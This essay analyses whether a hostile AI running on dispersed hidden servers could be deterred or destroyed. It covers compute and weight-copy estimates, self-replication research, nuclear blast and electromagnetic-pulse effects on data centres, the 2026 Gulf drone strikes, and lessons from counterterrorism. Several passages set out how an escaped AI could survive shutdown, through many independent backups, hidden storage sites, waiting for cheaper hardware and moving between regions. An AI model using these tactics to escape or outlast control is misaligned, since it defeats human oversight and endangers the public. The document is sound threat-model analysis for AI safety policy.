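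Barnett is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. He accepts that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but argues that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share. If the world's total tripled and the five companies kept 71% of it, the amount outside them would also triple, from 4.4 million to 13 million H100-equivalents. The number of accelerators in smaller countries is already growing rapidly.

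### Storing the weights and running the copies

The stored file is much easier to spread than the running copies. A terabyte fits on a portable drive that costs about as much as a pair of shoes, and takes a little more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people on every continent may have the complete file within a day.

Keeping the weights private helps less than it might seem because, as Barnett points out, developers make many copies during training. They load the weights onto many machines and save the model at intervals in case something goes wrong. If a government later ordered a company to delete a dangerous model, other governments would have no reliable way to check that every copy was gone, a problem Barnett considers unsolved.

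An AI that loses its running copies can recover only if a person or a surviving program loads a stored copy of its weights onto suitable hardware. A government that shut down every running copy would stop the AI for the time being, even if thousands of drives still held the weights. It would then have to keep anyone from starting the model again.

A single copy of an AI model is easy to restart. Barnett writes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 accelerators, but that a cluster of only a few can run it. He therefore thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster that nobody monitors. His definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is broad and includes models that could help develop a more dangerous successor. If he is right, a model running on a few hidden servers could do serious harm.

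Karnofsky also considers an AI escaping in a world where people have deliberately restricted human-level AI to a small part of the available hardware. He quotes Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One escaped AI could break into enough servers to run a few copies of itself, and their number might then grow quickly. But each stage of growth would require more hardware, electricity and payments, which people could notice.

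The more servers a hidden AI uses, the more likely it is to be discovered. Suppose that each server has a 1% chance of being found in any month, independently of the others. An AI with five servers would have a 95% chance of losing none in a month. An AI with 8,000 servers, enough for a million copies of Large 3, would lose about 80 in the first month. Its existence would almost certainly become known, although 99% of its servers would still be hidden. Real investigators would probably find more, since the first servers they found could lead them to others with the same payments, suppliers or network traffic.

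For a nuclear threat, where the servers are matters more than whether people know that the AI exists. If a million copies ran on 8,000 scattered servers, most of the servers might not be found for months, which would support the claim that retaliation would have no clear target. But Karnofsky describes a much larger force of several hundred million copies, which he notes would outnumber the active and reserve members of the American armed forces by more than a hundred to one. A million copies would be about half the size of those forces.

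He also suggests that the AI systems might keep a huge population in a small space, perhaps underground. The copies take up very little room, but their electricity use would be hard to conceal. Even with NVIDIA's best figure, 300 million copies of Large 3 would need 2.4 gigawatts, more than a fifth of New York City's peak demand, which Epoch AI puts at 11 gigawatts. The site would need large power lines or its own power station, and its cooling equipment would have to release the heat somewhere. Barnett lists satellite images, analysis of power supplies and purchase records among the ways to find hidden data centres. These methods suit a site of that size much better than a single 10-kilowatt server in an office building.

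Copies of a model on scattered servers can work together through ordinary messages, since each server holds the complete model. Training a better model is much harder for them, because the accelerators have to exchange large amounts of data throughout the process. Mistral used 3,800 recent accelerators to train Large 4, according to Gerke. Researchers are working on ways to train models across distant sites, and Barnett lists this among developments that could put AI beyond governments' control.

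Better methods are also reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a training run that takes 3,800 accelerators today would take about 140 of the same kind after three years. The computing power needed to run a model doesn't necessarily fall as fast, but it often falls too, because better methods can make a smaller model as capable as an older, larger one. The limits on a hidden population in 2026 may therefore not last long.

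### Evidence that AI can persist outside its developer's control

To persist outside its developer's control, an AI would have to copy its weights onto other machines, start working copies there and keep them running when people tried to remove them. Researchers call this combination of abilities autonomous replication and adaptation, and Barnett writes that future systems may have it. He expects that a dangerous system with these abilities would be extraordinarily difficult to shut down once released. He also notes that some systems might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm.

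Researchers have tested the first two parts. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that some open-weight models set up working copies of themselves on deliberately vulnerable test machines. This makes it more plausible that an AI could spread without human help. It is much weaker evidence about well-defended computers, and it doesn't show that the copies could stay on a machine for months while its owner tried to remove them.

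Activity on many computers isn't evidence that an AI has spread either, because a model running entirely in its developer's data centre can send emails, rent services or attack networks in fifty countries. If the developer shut the model down, all of this would stop, except for any ordinary software it had left behind. To tell whether the AI had spread, investigators would need to find the model itself running on machines that the developer didn't control.

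Open-weight models already run on machines outside the large data centres, because their developers allow it. Large 4 will probably be running in many countries within days of its release. Its copies will mostly answer questions and write software for whoever started them, and each owner will be able to turn their copy off.

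## What could nuclear weapons destroy if the copies were spread out?

A government that could not deter a hostile AI might try to destroy it instead. Schelling would have called this brute force, because its success would not depend on what the AI valued. The government would need to know which computers to attack, and its weapons would have to disable them.

Nuclear weapons can damage computers in two ways. The blast, heat and fire from an explosion near the ground wreck the buildings that house them. A high-altitude explosion leaves buildings standing but produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids across a whole region.

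### Blast damage to buildings

The bombing of Hiroshima gives a rough idea of how far blast damage reaches. The bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, meaning that it released as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT, and it destroyed most buildings within about 1.6 km. Many modern warheads have yields of around 100 kilotons. The damage radius grows with the cube root of the yield, so such a warhead would have a damage radius of about

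1.6 km × (100 ÷ 15)^(1/3) ≈ 3 km.

A circle of that radius covers about 28 square kilometres.

Most of Hiroshima's buildings were wooden, but a few made of reinforced concrete stayed standing close to the explosion. A solidly built data centre 3 km away might therefore keep its walls. It would probably stop working anyway, because its servers depend on power lines and cooling equipment that are much easier to destroy.

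Rock gives far better protection, as Wohlstetter's figures for deep shelters show. Servers in a deep tunnel would gain some of this protection, but they would still need electricity and cooling. Unless they had an underground power station, an attacker could strike the cables and cooling equipment at the surface.

### How far the world's arsenals would stretch

The nine nuclear-armed states had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, including 4,012 that were deployed.

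Attacking the largest AI data centres would take only a small share of the deployed nuclear warheads. Assigning two to each of the 86 sites in Epoch AI's database, in case one failed, would use 172, or about 4%.

Destroying all 86 sites would still leave an estimated 56% of the world's AI computing power, or about 8.4 million H100-equivalents based on January's total. That could run about 130 million copies of a model like Mistral's Large 3. To reach that number, the AI would have to take over every remaining accelerator, and many might lose power or their network connection in the attack. But fewer copies could keep running on a small part of the remaining hardware.

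Destroying scattered servers would take many more warheads. If the 8,000 servers needed to run a million copies were each in a different town, all the world's deployed warheads could destroy only about half of them, even if none failed or missed. In practice, many servers would be close together in the same cities, so fewer warheads would be enough. But no government controls all nine nuclear arsenals, and one that used its whole arsenal against servers would have nothing left to deter other states.

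These calculations assume that the attacker knows where the servers are. Suppose it knows only that a server is somewhere in Bahrain, which has an area of only about 780 square kilometres. Covering the country with circles of 28 square kilometres would take at least 28 warheads, and more in practice because circles leave gaps unless they overlap. It would also kill much of the population to destroy one server. Exploding every warhead in the world's military stockpiles would cover about 273,000 square kilometres, less than 0.2% of the Earth's land.

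One advantage of a warhead over a smaller weapon is that a single explosion could destroy a whole district if investigators had traced a server there but not to a particular building. A local government willing to help could cut off the district's electricity and search it, so this advantage would matter mainly in a country whose government refused. An attack there could start a nuclear war if that government or an ally had nuclear weapons.

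### The cost to people in cities

If the 900,000 residents of Wohlstetter's example city were spread evenly over its 104 square kilometres, about 245,000 of them would live within 3 km of a data centre in the middle of the city. A 100-kiloton warhead that killed half of those people would kill about 120,000. Ten such strikes on similar cities would kill about 1.2 million.

The assumption that half would die is illustrative, but the scale is realistic. A much smaller weapon killed an estimated 70,000 to 140,000 people at Hiroshima by the end of 1945. Fires and burns would also kill people outside the 3 km circle. If the warhead exploded at ground level, radioactive fallout could kill others many kilometres downwind.

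A nuclear strike on a large AI campus on open land would endanger fewer people than a strike on servers in office buildings and universities, which would often have thousands of people nearby. An AI that moved from large campuses to rented machines simply to avoid being switched off might therefore end up where a strike would kill more people.

Some important clusters are also close to the capitals of nuclear powers. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) cites an estimate that 50 to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, on the outskirts of Washington. An American president who used nuclear weapons against them would be bombing the suburbs of his own capital, although he could cut off the data centres' electricity instead.

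### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon against a data centre, but Iran has attacked several with drones. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and an explosion nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

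AWS divides its cloud into regions, each made up of several "availability zones" with separate buildings, power and cooling, so that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others working. The drones disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reports that the third kept running, though some of its services suffered. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes that standard recovery plans, which rely on other zones to take over when one fails, did not work when two failed at once.

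The delivery and ride-hailing company Careem, two payment firms and several large banks in the UAE soon reported disruptions. According to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), nobody had confirmed that the damage to AWS caused the banks' problems.

The drones caused this without destroying many servers. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* describes an internal AWS document, obtained by Business Insider, about one of the Dubai sites. The document recorded significant structural damage but only 14 racks of servers out of service, with five more affected. Water from firefighting had got into the building, and the cooling had failed.

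Repairs took far longer than AWS first suggested. In early March it said restoring full power and connectivity would take at least a day. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). A second zone there failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. It said the Bahrain damage had spread across several zones and exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Keeping copies in more than one zone had not been enough, because the same conflict damaged several zones.

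Customers that could move to another part of the world did much better. Careem moved its services between regions overnight and announced the next day that they were fully restored. Red Hat, a software company whose customers used the damaged region, advised them in *AWS Outage* (2026) to recover from remote backups, ideally in Europe. AWS said that most customers in both regions had already moved by the time it declared the data lost.

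An AI could move in much the same way. One that had stored its weights only in Bahrain could have lost them all, but a second copy in Frankfurt would have kept the model intact. The AI would then have needed spare accelerators in Europe and a way to pay for them.

The strikes also show that it takes little force to disable a data centre at a known address. Drones with conventional explosives put these sites out of service for months, so a government able to attack with drones would gain little by using a nuclear warhead instead. Using one would risk far more deaths and nuclear retaliation from another state.

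Data centre owners have begun to respond by spreading out their buildings and saying less about their locations. The UAE is considering replacing a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus with a network of data centres across the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026), an Oracle executive says his company is reluctant to reveal the locations of all its data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. These precautions are meant for wars between states, but if a hostile AI were running in those buildings, they would also leave an attacker with more targets to find.

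### What a high-altitude pulse does to electronics

Vermeer considers a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) as a last resort against an AI that threatens an imminent catastrophe and has spread around the world or is likely to. He looks only at technical measures that might work globally and that the United States could take quickly on its own. The other two measures he examines are shutting down the internet and releasing specialised AI tools to compete with the hostile AI or remove it from infected machines.

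He leaves out strikes on power stations and computing sites because he thinks they would be hard to extend to the whole world. He also leaves out attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though he considers these probably critical to an overall strategy. His analysis therefore covers what a pulse could destroy, and the case for threatening to use one would need a separate argument.

A HEMP has three parts, E1, E2 and E3. E1 is a very fast, intense pulse and does the most damage to electronics. E2 has effects similar to those of lightning. E3 is slower and can severely damage the long-distance power grid. Vermeer concentrates on E1 as the weapon against the AI and treats E3 mainly as a source of damage to everyone else.

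The standard estimate of E1 has a peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre. A piece of metal one centimetre long that acted as an antenna would pick up

50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts,

which could be enough to destroy small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more energy, so equipment attached to long cables is more vulnerable. Using a bigger bomb doesn't help much, because the field stops growing at about this strength once the yield passes a certain threshold.

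The walls of a building weaken the pulse before it reaches the equipment inside. Vermeer gives the example of a windowless building with metal siding, which reduces the field by 20 decibels, or tenfold. The same one-centimetre antenna would then pick up only about 50 volts. Masonry and concrete give weaker but still significant protection. Many modern devices also have built-in protection against static electricity, which would help against E1, though how much is hard to predict.

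The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 250 miles (about 400 km) above the Pacific in 1962, which produced a powerful electromagnetic pulse, according to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua. This test is limited evidence about a modern data centre. The electronics of 1962 were very different, and Vermeer writes that a burst generally has to be below 100 km to produce peak field strengths on the ground.

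### How much land a pulse would cover

Vermeer estimates that the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear burst below an altitude of 100 km could affect more than a million square kilometres. Most of that area would receive less than half the peak field, and only about 100,000 square kilometres would receive more than three-quarters of it. A circle of that size has a radius of about 180 km, whereas blast damage from a 100-kiloton warhead extends about 3 km.

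| | Blast from a 100-kiloton warhead | HEMP above 75% of peak strength |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered by one explosion | About 28 square km | About 100,000 square km |
| Explosions to cover the contiguous United States | About 290,000 | 50 to 100 |
| Explosions to cover a tenth of the Earth's land | About 540,000 | About 150 |
| Would it stop an ordinary server? | Very probably | Highly uncertain |

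Each blast figure is the area divided by 28 square kilometres, so it is a minimum. The HEMP figures come from Vermeer, who chose a tenth of the Earth's land as an extreme illustration and didn't work out which tenth would hold the AI's computers. At the same rate, covering all the land would take about 1,500 bursts.

The world has enough warheads for either number, but an attacker would also need warheads of a suitable design and missiles that could carry them to the right places. It couldn't set off all the bursts in an area at once, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that produces the pulse. Vermeer says the necessary wait between bursts is unknown. During that wait, copies elsewhere could send data away or disconnect equipment if they realised what was happening.

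A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is better suited than blast to attacking an AI whose computers nobody can locate, because it can affect a whole region. But a server in a metal-clad building might keep working while less protected equipment in nearby hospitals or water systems failed.

### Four conditions for using HEMP

Vermeer argues that HEMP would be a viable response only under four assumptions.

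To stop the AI, the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would have to damage or disrupt enough of its main infrastructure. Vermeer doubts that anyone could predict whether it would, because the result depends on shielding, the direction of cables and many other details that vary between buildings. The construction of large data centres, which might be the main targets, may shield them especially well. The electricity grid is a more promising target, since even an undamaged server stops without power. However, some data centres have backup generators, and Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintenance.

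Vermeer thinks that the United States has enough suitable weapons, or could practically acquire them, to attack a small series of targets such as all the data centres in one country. A global attack would probably take hundreds of bursts. For the smaller attack, other methods would usually be better. If the government knew which data centres to hit, Vermeer writes, it might cut the power to a cluster of them or to a whole region, with less damage to everyone else.

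The attack would also have to hurt the AI's plans more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back. People would lose electricity, communications and computers that they might need to find the remaining copies. Vermeer thinks the attack would be extremely counterproductive if the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups.

This condition is easier to meet early on, while an AI still depends on the public grid and on people to repair its machines. Losing the grid might then stop it almost completely. But it would also be more exposed to ordinary measures, such as a planned power cut that engineers could reverse.

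Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from answering with their own weapons. A global HEMP attack would cripple their infrastructure as well as the AI's. Vermeer writes that unless the United States had credibly explained its purpose to them, the attack would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Even nuclear-armed American allies might respond. A warhead aimed at a single data centre in or near another nuclear power would carry the same danger, since radar operators could not tell from its flight path what it was meant to destroy.

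An agreement among the nuclear powers could reduce this danger, but it would also make the attack less necessary. Governments that trusted one another enough to allow nuclear explosions over their own territory could probably agree to switch off their own data centres or parts of their grids. HEMP would then be useful mainly over countries that stayed outside the agreement or whose governments had lost control of the power supply.

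Vermeer concludes that all four assumptions are extremely unlikely to hold together, especially for a global attack. His paper is a preliminary assessment with no new experiments. Because the effect of shielding is uncertain, a pulse might do more damage to servers than he expects. That would make the first condition easier to meet but would also do more damage to people's own computers.

### Destroying every copy of the weights

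Destroying most of an AI's running copies is much easier than destroying every stored copy of its weights. Suppose that strikes destroy 90% of the world's computing sites at random, and that an AI has stored its weights at 50 sites. If each has a 90% chance of destruction, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 stored copies are lost is

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%.

On average, five would survive. If the AI's running copies were spread evenly across the world's sites, their number would fall by about 90%, for example from one million to about 100,000.

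The table gives the chance of losing every stored copy for different numbers of sites, under the same assumption.

| Sites storing the weights | Strikes destroy 90% of sites | Strikes destroy 99% of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 200 | Less than 0.0001% | 13% |
| 500 | Practically zero | 0.7% |

An attack that destroyed 99% of sites would have a good chance of eliminating an AI with 50 backups, but not one with 500. Extra backups would require very few resources from the AI.

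This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the sites are independent. If the 50 sites were in five groups of ten, and a strike on a group always destroyed all ten, the chance of losing everything would rise to 0.9^5, or about 59%. The same problem arose on a smaller scale in the Gulf war, when a customer with data in several Bahrain zones had fewer independent copies than zones.

An attacker who learned where all the sites were could also destroy them together. If there is a one-in-ten chance that investigators obtain a full list of the AI's storage sites and the attacker then destroys them all, the chance of losing every copy is at least 10%, however many sites there are. An AI could reduce this risk by making sure that no single copy or human ally knew all the locations, but checking that the backups still worked would then be harder.

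HEMP would damage many nearby sites together, so here too the copies' chances of survival would not be independent. But it is a poor weapon against stored files. Vermeer lists the length of connected wires and whether a device is switched on among the things that affect the damage. An unplugged drive in a drawer is off and has no long cable attached, so it might well survive a pulse that ruined the servers in the same building.

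A real attacker would start with the largest known sites rather than strike at random, so computing power would fall faster than the number of sites. Attacking the 86 sites Epoch AI lists would miss almost every small server room and portable drive. The weights would therefore be more likely to survive than in the random calculation, but the running copies would lose more computing power per warhead.

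Karnofsky's AI systems would still find it harder to overpower everyone else if strikes cut their number from 300 million to 30 million. But a smaller group that had already designed a biological weapon might need only a few copies to finish its work.

A surviving copy of the weights could be running on a new machine within hours if there were a working internet connection and suitable servers. But after strikes on 90% of the world's computing sites, accelerators would be scarce, as would the electricity, spare parts and technicians needed to keep them running, and people would be competing for the same supplies.

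## How far does the comparison with terrorists hold?

The comparison with terrorism is weaker evidence against deterrence than it first appears. Many American officials and scholars concluded that no threat of retaliation could stop a group like al-Qaeda, the Islamist network that killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001. Its members were scattered and hidden, and a dispersed AI population might seem impossible to deter for much the same reasons. But later research found that threats can influence some terrorists and many of the people they depend on.

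### The American doctrine of 2002

In a June 2002 speech at West Point, the American military academy, President George W. Bush described deterrence as the promise of massive retaliation against nations. He said it "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks with no nation or citizens to defend," but also that Cold War strategies still applied in some cases (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2002).

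His government's National Security Strategy followed that September. Its chapter on weapons of mass destruction, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, says that traditional deterrence won't work against terrorists who deliberately kill innocent people, whose fighters seek martyrdom, and whose "most potent protection is statelessness."

Only statelessness clearly applies to a dispersed AI population. Running on scattered servers doesn't make an AI want to die or to destroy things for the sake of it. Anyone who borrows the 2002 argument therefore needs separate reasons to think an AI wouldn't mind what retaliation could do to it.

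The chapter concluded that the United States should sometimes attack first, even when the time and place of an enemy attack were uncertain. That conclusion makes sense if an opponent cannot be deterred, but acting on it weakens whatever deterrence remains. *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002), a RAND study for the American defence department, describes the same difficulty. The United States was trying to eradicate terrorist organisations, and they knew it, so there was no obvious bargain to offer them. A government that meant to delete every copy of an AI would also have nothing to offer it in return for restraint.

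Even the 2002 strategy kept some forms of deterrence. The White House expected that limiting the harm from an attack would help discourage enemies, which is deterrence by denial. According to the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva, the government's separate counterterrorism strategy included a long discussion of deterring states that sponsored terrorists.

### Deterring the parts of a network

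Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, traces the literature on deterring terrorists to the reaction after September 2001. In an early work, Davis and Jenkins took up the defence department's question of what members of al-Qaeda valued and how the United States could threaten it. They concluded that deterrence alone was "both too limiting and too naive", and wrote instead about influence, which ranged from winning people over to crushing a group as a warning to others.

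Davis and Jenkins's most useful idea was to stop treating al-Qaeda as a single opponent. It had leaders, lieutenants, financiers, suppliers, recruiters, foot soldiers, religious figures and sympathetic populations, all with different things to lose. Bin Laden might have had nothing that could be threatened, but a rich man who secretly sent him money had a family, a fortune and a reputation. Even a foot soldier who was willing to die usually wanted the attack to succeed, and Davis and Jenkins found that hardened terrorists disliked missions with a high risk of failure.

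In *Deterring Terrorism*, Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) argued that deterrence could work against terrorists. They answered the common objections that terrorists are irrational, are too committed to fear punishment, and have no "return address" for retaliation. They rejected the claim that terrorists are irrational because terrorist groups rank their goals and choose methods to suit them. Suicide bombing, for example, has usually been part of a campaign to force concessions from a government.

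Trager and Zagorcheva considered terrorists' commitment the hardest problem, but they pointed out that a large attack takes years and needs help from less committed people. In Hamburg in 1996, Mohamed Atta began planning and recruiting for the September 2001 attacks. Over the next five years he and his associates arranged money, visas, housing and flying lessons. A threat can work better at an early stage, when success is still uncertain.

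Suppose a successful attack would be worth 100 units to a financier, and the risk of arrest gives him an expected loss of 10 units. If the plot has a 5% chance of success when its organisers first approach him, his expected gain is 5, less than the expected loss, so he stays out. If they approach him just before the attack, when its chance of success is 80%, his expected gain is 80 and he joins despite the same risk.

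A government could apply this to AI by punishing people for the first steps, such as using a false name to rent servers for an AI system. The renter might have no idea whether the AI's larger plans would succeed, and even a modest chance of prison might deter them.

Trager and Zagorcheva replied to the claim that terrorists have no return address. They argued that governments do find terrorists when they make it a priority. Many groups work from known bases, and groups without a known base tend to be smaller. A government can also hurt a group's cause without finding its members, for example by helping the group's local opponents or restricting its fundraising.

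They added that if a government can't find terrorists well enough to threaten them, it can't destroy them by force either. The same holds for an AI on hidden servers.

### Two campaigns in the southern Philippines

Trager and Zagorcheva tested their argument on two armed groups in the Philippines. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) wanted more autonomy for the Moros, the Muslims of the south. It had opened its camps to foreign militants at bin Laden's request and had links with Jemaah Islamiah, a militant group active across Southeast Asia. In 2000 the Philippine army overran the MILF's main base, but the group fought on, so its members evidently cared more about their cause than about their own safety.

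After September 2001, the American and Philippine governments threatened the cause of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF). The United States said it might add the MILF to its list of foreign terrorist organisations, which would restrict the group's fundraising abroad. It also warned that the region would lose $30 million in American aid unless the MILF cut its ties to Jemaah Islamiah. Meanwhile, the Philippine government continued to negotiate over Moro demands. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah, and it later gave the army intelligence for operations against other militants.

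The American and Philippine governments used force against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group that got most of its money from kidnapping. About 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part in an operation against it in the first half of 2002. They killed several hundred of its members, but most of the leaders survived. The group moved from Basilan island to Jolo island and carried out more bombings.

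Two groups are a small sample, and the governments' methods weren't the only difference between them. The MILF had a local cause that the United States could easily tolerate, while Abu Sayyaf mostly wanted ransom money. Trager and Zagorcheva say they can only speculate about whether the threats helped the peace talks, which had begun before 2001. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that the threats changed how the MILF dealt with al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah.

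Trager and Zagorcheva also describe a limited bargain between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. In 1996 an Israeli bombardment drove 400,000 people from their homes in Lebanon without stopping Hezbollah's rockets. The two sides then agreed that Hezbollah wouldn't attack targets inside Israel and Israel wouldn't attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged the agreement generally successful. It restrained both sides for years but didn't change what either wanted, and they were at war again in the summer of 2006, a few months after the article appeared.

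An AI counterpart of the MILF might be a system with modest aims that was helping a more dangerous one. A government could offer to leave it running if it stopped helping. Threatening to delete every AI system, regardless of what it did, would rule out such an offer and give systems with different aims a reason to cooperate. Trager and Zagorcheva similarly warn that using force against every terrorist group gives the groups a common enemy.

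### Opponents that no threat can move

Trager and Zagorcheva concede that some terrorists cannot be deterred. If a group will run any risk for its cause, and its preferences are exactly the opposite of the government's, no threat is severe enough to deter it and no offer would suit both sides. They thought few groups fitted this description, and for the United States they could identify only parts of the al-Qaeda network.

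Davis and Jenkins made a similar distinction. Some terrorists have practical political goals and will stop once they achieve them. Others, such as bin Laden, are "insatiable" and will find new objectives if they achieve the old ones. Governments usually have to destroy, divert or isolate this second group.

The objection that a hostile AI would be impossible to deter, because it would resemble bin Laden more than the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), holds for an AI that wanted people dead above everything else. But an AI that wanted as many resources as possible would still prefer some to none, even if its ambitions had no limit, so people could threaten to leave it with less than it would have had by holding back.

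A threat of retaliation can also appear to work when a group is only giving up small attacks while it prepares a much larger one. Trager and Zagorcheva call this temporary deterrence and warn that the quiet could make a government complacent. They didn't expect terrorists to wait very long, because long preparations are more likely to be discovered. An AI on thousands of hidden servers would also risk discovery, but it might gain much more from waiting, since suitable hardware is becoming more common and better methods may let each machine run more copies. A quiet period would help people only if they used it to find the servers or improve their defences.

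Past terrorism is also a poor test of how well threats of retaliation work, because the United States rarely carried them out. Trager and Zagorcheva cite figures showing 2,400 terrorist incidents against it between 1983 and 1998, and it retaliated militarily three times. Davis and Jenkins believed this record had encouraged bin Laden to think he could drive the Americans out of the Middle East, though they noted that others disagreed. An AI deciding whether to believe a threat could likewise look at what governments had done after smaller incidents.

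### Comparing the two cases part by part

The comparison is more precise when it treats the parts of a terrorist network separately. The middle column of the table draws on Davis and Jenkins and on Trager and Zagorcheva.

| Part of a terrorist network | What a government can threaten | Counterpart in a dispersed AI population |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Their power and their control of the group | Perhaps none, since any copy could take over the planning |
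| Members | The success of their mission; for some, life and liberty | Running copies, which the AI can replace from stored weights |
| Financiers | Wealth, liberty and reputation | Few donors, but people and companies that handle its money |
| Havens | Camps and safe territory | Buildings with suitable servers |
| State sponsors | The government's survival and trade | A government that knowingly protects it |
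| Sympathisers | Their safety and hopes for a better life | Human helpers and admirers |
| Political aims | Concessions that the government could withdraw | Depends on what the AI wants |

Terrorist groups have leaders and specialists who are hard to replace. In 2003 the Philippine military captured and killed Fathur Rohman al-Ghozi, who had taught bomb-making to militants from many countries at a Moro Islamic Liberation Front camp. An AI would not lose expertise in this way if it lost some of its copies.

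Some counterterrorism methods are much less useful against AI. Wilner's *Deterring Rational Fanatics* uses targeted killings of the Taliban in Afghanistan to show how deterrence can affect an armed group. Commanders who expect an attack may spend more time hiding and less time organising. Copies of an AI might also take precautions, but if every copy could do the commander's job, there is no close equivalent to killing a commander.

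An AI also doesn't need to persuade new copies to join it. Davis and Jenkins describe how a typical al-Qaeda attacker became dissatisfied, met people with extreme ideas, joined the organisation, trained at a camp and then returned to ordinary life. Police can intervene at each stage, for example by closing the camp or placing an informer among the recruits. If an AI's copies have the same goals, a new one skips all these stages.

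Identical copies of an AI have a weakness that terrorists don't. A captured militant can reveal only what that person knows and is willing to tell. If investigators seized a hostile AI's weights, they could run a copy in isolation and test it thousands of times. A deception that worked on their copy might work on many others, unless the AI had noticed the loss and changed its methods.

A suicide bomber may see martyrdom as a reward, and a terrorist group may want its enemy to retaliate because the deaths of bystanders bring it recruits. There is no particular reason to expect an AI to value its own destruction. Bombing a data centre wouldn't create new copies of the AI, but civilian deaths might turn people against the government responsible and make some more willing to help the AI.

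The difference matters less if the AI considers individual copies expendable, as Shulman expects. Such a copy might accept deletion as readily as a martyr accepts death, though a threat to its goals could still influence it. Similarly, Davis and Jenkins noticed that would-be martyrs find dying in a failed mission much less appealing than dying in a successful one.

Al-Qaeda depended partly on donors for money. In November 2002, American investigators said they had traced tens of millions of dollars flowing to it, mostly from Saudi sources. An AI might earn its own money, leaving no donors to threaten. It would still need bank accounts and a way to pay for servers, and the people or companies providing these would have something to lose.

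A hidden AI population might also need far more money than a terrorist group. At Mistral's price for Large 4, running 10,000 copies could take about as much as al-Qaeda received, while running a million would take perhaps a hundred times as much.

Governments can try to change what a group's supporters believe. Besides denial, Wilner covers delegitimisation, which means attacking the moral or religious case for violence. According to Davis and Jenkins, a would-be martyr must believe that the act is right, that the future would be unbearable without it, that heaven will reward him and that his family won't suffer unreasonably. Weakening any of these beliefs might change his mind.

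An AI's human helpers might expect money, a place in the world the AI was building, or protection from other people. Governments could try to convince them that an AI powerful enough to take over would have no reason to keep its promises. Persuading them could deprive the AI of people to rent servers and repair machines, but it would have little effect on an AI that no longer needed human help.

To discourage biological attacks, Davis and Jenkins also wanted opinion-formers in the Middle East to explain that a disease released in the United States would probably spread to their own countries, where it could kill huge numbers of people. An AI can't catch a disease, so this warning would matter to it only insofar as it needed people. The warning could matter a great deal to a human helper who knew or suspected what the AI was planning.

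The Moro Islamic Liberation Front wanted autonomy, which a government could grant in part and then threaten to withdraw. People could make a similar arrangement with an AI only if they knew what it wanted and could safely give it some of that. Trager and Zagorcheva note that releasing prisoners gives a government little lasting influence, because it can't easily reverse the release. Giving an AI many unsupervised computers could have the same drawback.

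### Governments and companies that host an AI

Davis and Jenkins doubted that nuclear weapons would often be suitable for retaliation against al-Qaeda, even after an attack with weapons of mass destruction, because the terrorists "fade into the woodwork." They proposed that the United States threaten the terrorists' hosts instead, by announcing that it might attack any state or organisation that even tolerated terrorists acquiring such weapons within its borders. The United States would also act on weaker evidence than usual.

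Threatening hosts is more promising because they have territory and property to lose. The legal scholar Philip Heymann (2001) observed that the September 2001 attackers needed Afghanistan as a haven to plan and finance an attack that other terrorist havens would not have accepted. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that powerful states can deter sponsors more easily from supporting large attacks than from supporting small ones, since everyone expects the response to match the attack's scale.

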